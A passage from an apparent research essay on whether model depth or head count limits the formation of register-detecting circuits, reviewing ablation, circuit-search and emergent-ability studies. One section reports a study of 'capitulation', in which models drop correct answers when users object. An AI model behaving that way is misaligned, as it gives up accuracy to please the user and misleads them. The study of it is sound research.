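So a single direction has a large effect on what the models write, and the effect is at least as strong in the smallest of the three as in the largest. It is less clear whether the effect concerns register, because much of what the study measures may be subject matter. The Qwen nouns include "consciousness", "reality" and "existence", which indicate a topic, and people can discuss consciousness casually or in academic prose. The disclaimers in Gemma's answers are a better example of register, since they are stock phrases tied to a situation.

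Counting nouns can also make damaged text look like a change of register. Amplifying the Qwen feature enough to put philosophy into recipes made the text repetitive, with only 39 per cent of its normal variety of words. The usual checks for broken output, which look for looping words and very short answers, flagged only about 2 per cent of it. The result is more convincing for Llama, because its text stayed as varied as before and 83 per cent of the amplified answers to practical prompts passed a stricter check for repetition.

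Feature names need similar caution, because researchers usually choose them by reading the texts on which the feature is most active. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen named one Gemma feature for self-disclaimers and comparisons with humans. When they pushed it moderately in the negative direction, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97 to 61 per cent, as the name would suggest. But the share written in a collective "we" rose from 6 to 100 per cent, and the text remained fluent. A feature labelled "legal register" could likewise have effects that its name doesn't suggest when an experiment changes its strength.

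Training seems to determine which voice a model uses. Words such as "philosophy", "reality" and "meaning" each appeared in fewer than 9 per cent of the base Qwen model's introspective answers, but in 25 to 34 per cent after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning doesn't change the number of layers or heads. The comparison is loose because the base model can't use the chat format and needed different prompts.

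The paper also reports an apparent threshold in depth within Qwen, though this is probably at least partly a measurement effect. Layer 12 had no features that were strongly specific to the philosophical answers, while layers 20 and 24 had 11 each. But a feature counted only if its average activation in those answers was at least 5, and activations grow with depth. The top-ranked feature had a magnitude of only 2.0 at layer 12, compared with 11.9 at layer 20 and 29.1 at layer 24, so a fixed cutoff would miss a weak early signal.

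### Formal and plain wording in a small and a large model

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* comes closest to comparing register across model sizes. It compares GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, with Gemma 2 9B. It tests both models on 241 sets of short texts, most of which express the same content in different forms. One set goes from "Pursuant to Article 12, Section 3 of the aforementioned statute" through a moderately formal version to "Based on what the law says". Others pair posts full of emoji with standard English, or mathematical symbols with words.

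In both GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and Gemma (42 layers), the features most specific to one kind of text reflected its form more than its content. Different wordings of the same content shared few of these features, with an average overlap of 0.15 in GPT-2 Small and 0.18 in Gemma, where 1 means identical sets. Across all active features, texts with the same content were more alike than texts with different content in both models. The two models thus separate form from content in much the same way, despite their different numbers of layers.

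That result concerns surface cues. Only the formal texts contain "pursuant" and "aforementioned", so a feature that detects either word would pass the test. The averages also include mathematics and computer code, where the differences in form are much greater than those between registers.

The study tested whether the models use the features by removing them and checking whether the predicted next word changed. Removing features for German changed up to about 58 per cent of GPT-2 Small's predictions, and removing those for Spanish changed up to about 91 per cent of Gemma's. Removing the features for formal English changed almost nothing in either model.

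One or both models may still use register. The formal and casual prompts called for facts that don't depend on it, such as the year of George Washington's birth, which is 1732 in any register. A fair test would need prompts where the register changes the right continuation, such as the one about the deposit.

The two models also differ in much more than layers and heads. The study reports that texts group by topic throughout GPT-2 Small but only in the final layer of Gemma. However, it examined no layer of Gemma before layer 23, so its results don't show what happens in the first half of that model.

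### What the heads contribute

Most of what researchers know about context signals comes from studying MLP neurons or the residual stream, so the role of attention heads is easy to overlook. Plausibly, heads collect cues from across the text and MLP neurons turn the total into a clear signal. Gurnee and colleagues conjecture something like the second step, though they didn't trace the heads involved. Many small pieces of evidence may point to Python code, but a text either is Python or isn't, so a neuron that stays off when the total evidence is low and levels off once it is high enough would be useful.

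*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) examines attention heads in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Many languages have a formal and an informal "you", and a translator may need an earlier sentence to choose between them. The researchers made individual heads attend almost entirely along a chosen link between words and measured whether translations improved. In EuroLLM 1.7B, a European language model that can translate, one head already attended strongly along such a link in the formality test, but strengthening that attention did not change accuracy. None of the changes in formality accuracy was statistically significant.

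The paper attributes this partly to the method, which needs tests that are difficult for the models. If a model already picks the right form of "you" nearly every time, a better head can hardly improve its score. Ablating heads would have been more informative in that case, because accuracy had plenty of room to fall.

Some heads in the same study helped with several unrelated language phenomena and in more than one language pair. If register cues also pass through such general-purpose heads, a model might not need heads reserved for register. Having fewer heads would then make the register signal noisier before it disappeared.

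## Which mechanistic evidence would show that a size threshold is a circuit limit

Suppose researchers find a circuit for legal prose in a 24-layer model but not in a six-layer one. The smaller model may be unable to represent the circuit, but a training failure, competition for capacity or a measurement effect would explain the result equally well. The search might also have missed a working circuit in the smaller model. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change something about the smaller model and see whether the behaviour appears.

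### What each explanation predicts

The table gives predictions for seven changes to a model that seems to lack a behaviour. Adding heads at a fixed width makes each head smaller.

| Change | Representational limit | Training failure | Competition for capacity | Measurement effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a layer | Behaviour becomes possible if a step was missing | Success rate may rise or fall | Gradual gain, much like that from other added parameters | Smooth gain, even if the score jumps |
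| Add heads at fixed width | Helps only if heads were the shortage | Success rate often rises | Little change | Smooth change |
| Add width at fixed heads | No effect, if the limit holds at every width | Success rate may rise | Clear, gradual gain | Smooth gain |
| Train longer on similar text | No effect | Behaviour may appear suddenly | Little change once the loss levels off | Smooth gain |
| Change the seed | Every run fails | Some runs succeed | Most runs have a similarly weak circuit | Runs fall just above or below the cutoff |
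| Set the weights by hand | Impossible | Works, and further training keeps the circuit | Works, but other predictions get worse and further training weakens the circuit | Unnecessary, since the circuit already works |
| Amplify a partial circuit | No effect, since a necessary step is missing | Works if the parts have formed | Works, at some cost to other predictions | A small boost moves the score past the cutoff |

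One row of the table is seldom enough to identify the cause of a threshold. An extra layer also adds heads and parameters, so a gain from it is consistent with the explanation in every column. The gain is stronger evidence of a circuit limit if extra width doesn't help. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they tested models on sequences longer than those in training. One-layer models failed however wide they were, while some deeper ones succeeded.

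Researchers can refute a representational limit by setting the weights by hand, because one working set of weights shows that the model can represent the circuit. This is rarely practical for a language model, but they can guide training instead. Baherwani and colleagues did this by steering attention towards the right places. In their hidden-rule task, four-layer models made no progress on the longest sequences in 10,000 steps, but with this guidance they began to learn after about 100 steps. Because the guidance supplied part of the circuit, a stricter test would remove it afterwards and check that the model still works.

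Amplifying the planning features in Qwen3 was a test of the kind in the last row, and the smeared keys gave a one-layer model a missing step while adding almost no parameters. We can learn more about a small model from either of these interventions than from a failed search for a circuit.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched five Pythia models, from 70M to 1.4B parameters, for the circuit that copies a word from earlier in the text. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, so the target should come next. The researchers used words from four frequency bands and a mixture of all four, and ran each search three times with new words, which gave 75 circuits.

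The search program tries removing each connection between components and leaves it out if the output hardly changes. A large model often has several routes that do the same job, so slight differences between prompts can determine which one the program keeps. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three searches for the same condition, compared with 68 to 73 per cent in Pythia-70M. Yet a circuit from one search was about as accurate on another search's prompts as on the prompts used to find it.

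The larger models' circuits seemed more specialized than they were. The share of connections common to all five conditions fell from 74 per cent in the 70M model to 27 per cent in the 1.4B model, as if larger models handled rare and common words separately. But the connections that the program chose for only one condition helped almost as much with the others, providing 81 per cent of the benefit in the 70M model and 97 per cent in the 1.4B model. A search for legal and casual circuits could create the same false impression, which would be strongest in the largest models.

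Comparing circuits by their share of a model's connections can be misleading when the models have different totals. The copying circuit in Pythia-410M has nearly four times as many connections as the one in Pythia-1B, but it takes up a smaller share of the total, 4.4 per cent against 9.1 per cent. The 1B model has fewer layers and heads, so it has only about 10,000 connections in all, while the 410M model has about 81,000.

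Many studies also test circuits too leniently, by keeping all outgoing connections from a circuit's components, including those the search rejected. When Makou and colleagues applied this test to the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and by 85 in the 1.4B model. The lenient test can therefore make an incomplete circuit look complete, especially in a large model.

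To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained ten four-layer models on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model must copy a word from the prompt or answer from a table memorized in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the heads after the first layer damaged only copying, while ablating the MLPs in those layers damaged only the memorized answers. Circuits for the two rules shared 21 per cent of their combined connections, compared with 79 per cent for circuits found by repeated searches on one rule. The parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. If a model has separate circuits for different registers, the parts found on contracts should similarly help much less on chats.

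### Important for one task or for all of them

Ablating a circuit can damage a behaviour simply because the model needs those components for almost everything. Li and Subramani tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), using six tasks, including addition, science questions and naming the recipient, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they picked the 10 per cent of heads and MLPs that seemed most important. They defined a task's circuit as the components they picked for at least half of its examples.

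These circuits were consistent within a task. With one search method, the task's circuit covered a median of 89 per cent of the components picked for a single example. Ablating it usually did more damage than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLPs. But the circuit was hardly specific to its task, because ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points less on average.

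Circuits of individual neurons were specific to their task but not consistent. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29 points more than ablating another task's neurons, but the task's own neurons made up only about 4 per cent of those picked for a single example.

Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLPs. Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, has only six MLPs, so circuits for quite different tasks would probably include most of them. If ablating a supposed legal circuit makes such a model worse at contracts, researchers should check whether it harms copying or grammar just as much.

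The search method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. The circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (where 1 means identical), while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Anyone who uses different methods on a small and a large model may therefore mistake a difference between methods for a difference between models.

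### The best head out of hundreds

Pythia-70M has 48 attention heads and Pythia-12B has 1,440. If researchers score every head on how well it separates legal from casual text and report the best one, the larger model has 30 times as many chances to get a high score by luck.

Suppose no head carries information about register. The scores then vary around 0.50, the level of guessing. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.06, each head has a 0.135 per cent chance of scoring above 0.68, which is three standard deviations above guessing. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one of n heads scores above 0.68 is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)ⁿ.

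| Heads searched | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above the average | Expected best score | Chance that some head scores above 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.65 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.69 | 74% |

With a cutoff of 0.68, there is a 65 per cent chance that the large model will appear to have a "register head" and the small one will not, even though neither has any. The scores of real heads are often correlated, which makes this effect smaller.

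Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, corrected for the number of heads they tested. They studied capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects, in eight models with 336 to 1,920 heads. They shuffled the labels "gave in" and "held firm" 200 times and recorded the highest score of any head after each shuffle. They counted a head only if its score with the real labels beat 95 per cent of those highest scores.

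After the correction, the best head in Qwen2.5-0.5B no longer looked better than chance, because its score and the bar set by chance were both 0.742. The bar was only 0.701 for Llama 3.1 8B, even though that model has three times as many heads. The small model's scores were probably noisier because only 17 questions had produced both outcomes in it, compared with 84 in the large one. A fair comparison between sizes has to account for the amount of test data as well as the number of heads.

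In Qwen2.5-7B, 57 per cent of first-layer heads beat their individual chance thresholds, compared with 25 per cent in the middle third of the model. The output of heads that early can hardly reflect whether the model is about to give in, so they were probably responding to the wording of the objection. First-layer heads could also score well in a register experiment by responding to single words.

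Aamir and Bin Adil also report a size threshold for a direction in the residual stream that separates the two outcomes. The direction's score was below their cutoff of 0.70 in all five models with up to 3 billion parameters and above it in the three larger ones. In the Llama models, however, the score rose gradually with size, from 0.57 to 0.66 to 0.71, so where the threshold falls depends on the cutoff.

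Removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the share of answers the model reversed from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the direction had missed the cutoff, removing it lowered the share by 2.1 points, which the researchers treat as no effect. But the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1, which includes the larger model's fall of 4.8 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the smaller model lacks a mechanism that the larger one has.

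### Thresholds created by the score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many size thresholds come from pass-or-fail scoring, as in the example of the ten-token legal formula. If a model gets each token right with probability p and errors are independent, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L. As p rises steadily with model size, p^L stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply, while the expected number of wrong tokens, L × (1 − p), falls steadily. On arithmetic problems, models in the GPT-3 family showed a sharp threshold when the researchers counted correct answers and a smooth improvement when they counted the errors in the same answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the abilities that earlier work had listed as emergent appeared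 under two pass-or-fail scores.

A small test can make the threshold look even sharper. A model that gets each token of the legal formula right half the time gets the whole formula right about once in 1,000 attempts. On a test with 200 questions, it would have an 82 per cent chance of scoring zero. Schaeffer and colleagues added more arithmetic questions and found that even the smallest GPT-3 models performed above chance.

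Some thresholds remain when researchers change how they score performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their training loss. On two multiple-choice tests, both accuracy and the probability given to the correct answer improved only after the loss fell below a certain level. But this is a threshold in loss, not model size. If loss determines the ability, a small model that reaches the same loss should also gain it, whatever its number of layers and heads.

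Zhao and colleagues found a difference between depths that doesn't look like an effect of scoring. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order, then tested them on sentences where the two rules give different answers. With 80 seeds per depth, most three-layer models got about 70 per cent right. Most six-layer models got 100 per cent right, but some got none right because they consistently followed the word-order rule. The six-layer runs still formed separate clusters when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. A continuous score removes one source of false thresholds, but it can't show whether a real threshold comes from the architecture or from training.

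### Damage that the rest of the model hides

Backup heads are part of a wider phenomenon called self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for an ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this as

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. The difference, 0.3, is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families and sizes on ordinary text. It varied greatly from token to token, and the score sometimes rose after the ablation.

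Some self-repair happens without any other component changing its output. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. This measure is S in the normal run and S′ after the ablation, and

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so rescaling increases the effect of everything left in it. If S/S′ is 1.02 and the original score is 15, the rescaling adds 0.30 to the score. Losing the head's contribution of 0.5, which is also multiplied by 1.02, subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

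Heads that suppress the answer can also hide the damage from an ablation. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for naming the recipient, two heads normally lower the score of the name that the name-mover heads raise. When researchers ablate the name movers, these two heads have less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task to them. The circuit also seems to have true backup heads, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from suppressing heads that were already active in the intact model.

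Ablating one head at a time is a poor way to find backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), this method ranked a known backup head in GPT-2 Small above another head chosen at random only 60 per cent of the time (chance is 50 per cent). When the researchers first ablated the name mover heads and then looked for heads whose importance had grown, the figure rose to 94 per cent. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that the backup response in Pythia-410M grew as researchers removed, one by one, ten heads that retrieve the answer.

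Backup heads can complicate comparisons between model sizes. If a large model has more of them, ablating one head could seriously impair a small model and barely affect the large one, even though both use the same circuit. Researchers can reduce this problem by ablating progressively larger groups of heads and by measuring direct contributions as well as total effects.

### A test for registers

Researchers could test the claim for registers by training new models that vary the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the width independently. Combining 1, 2, 4 or 8 layers with 4, 8 or 16 heads per layer and a width of 256, 512 or 1,024 would give 36 architectures. All of them would train on the same text, including many contracts and chats.

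Five seeds per architecture would take 180 runs and show roughly where a threshold might be. But five failures are weak evidence, because an architecture that succeeds 45 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of failing five times in a row. Researchers should use about 60 seeds just below an apparent threshold. If all 60 fail, the true success rate is probably below 5 per cent.

Larger models usually learn more from each token, so researchers should compare checkpoints that have the same loss on general text, as well as the final models. One-layer models may never reach the loss of trained deeper models, so researchers can match them only with early checkpoints of those models.

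The test texts should cover each topic in each register, for example with a formal and a casual version of a text about rent and of one about pizza. The two versions should share as many content words as possible, but their pronouns and sentence structure have to differ because they help distinguish the registers. Half of the pairs should avoid giveaways such as "hereinafter", so that the model has to combine weaker cues. Both texts in a pair should end in the same words, such as "We will return the deposit", and neither should contain the possible continuations earlier, where an induction head could copy them.

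Detection and use need separate measures. For detection, the researchers could train a linear readout on the activations at the last word and test it on new topics. It should do better than the same readout on an untrained model. For use, they could compare the probabilities of a formal and a casual continuation:

m = log P("within") − log P("tmrw")

use = (m in the agreement − m in the chat) / 2

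If m is 3 in the agreement and 1 in the chat, use is 1 nat. The chat has made "tmrw" more likely, but a pass-or-fail test would show no effect of register because "within" is more likely than "tmrw" in both texts.

The next step is to find the responsible heads on half of the texts and test them on the other half, using shuffled labels to correct for the number of heads searched. Ablating these heads together should reduce the use of register more than ablating random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. It should also do little harm to an unrelated ability, such as copying. A one-layer model with four heads has only six possible pairs, so comparison with random pairs can't give strong evidence. In that case, researchers could instead copy a head's output from the agreement into the chat and see whether "within" becomes more likely.

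The grid also needs a control with a known result, and induction can serve as one. Induction heads should be missing in the one-layer models and present in the deeper ones. If the deeper models don't form them either, they have probably had too little training for their failures on register to be much evidence of a circuit limit.

The researchers should then try other ways of training the architectures that fail. They could train them for longer, on more contracts and chats, or on the register task alone. They could also add the register label as a training target at every position and later remove that target. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work by Snell and others in which training directly on a task made an ability appear in smaller models.

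The claim about layers would have strong support if the use of register stayed near zero below a certain depth, regardless of width, number of heads, seed or extra training, while deeper models with the same loss succeeded. Supplying the missing step through an intervention, without adding a layer, should also restore the behaviour. The claim about heads would need a similar threshold when the number of heads changes at a fixed depth and width, and extra width alone shouldn't remove it. These experiments can't test every setting of the weights, so showing that no setting could form the circuit in a smaller model would require a proof.

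A single small model that uses register reliably on new topics would refute the claim that its architecture cannot form the circuit, even if hundreds of other runs had failed. If it succeeds only with certain seeds, the other runs are training failures. If it succeeds only after training on more contracts and chats, competition for capacity is the more likely explanation. If use of register grows with depth from a value above zero, extra layers strengthen the circuit but aren't necessary for it.

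The answer may also depend on which cues a text contains. If one-layer models detect register in texts with words such as "hereinafter" but fail on texts without them, while two-layer models succeed on both, the limit would be on combining cues across several tokens rather than on detecting register in general.
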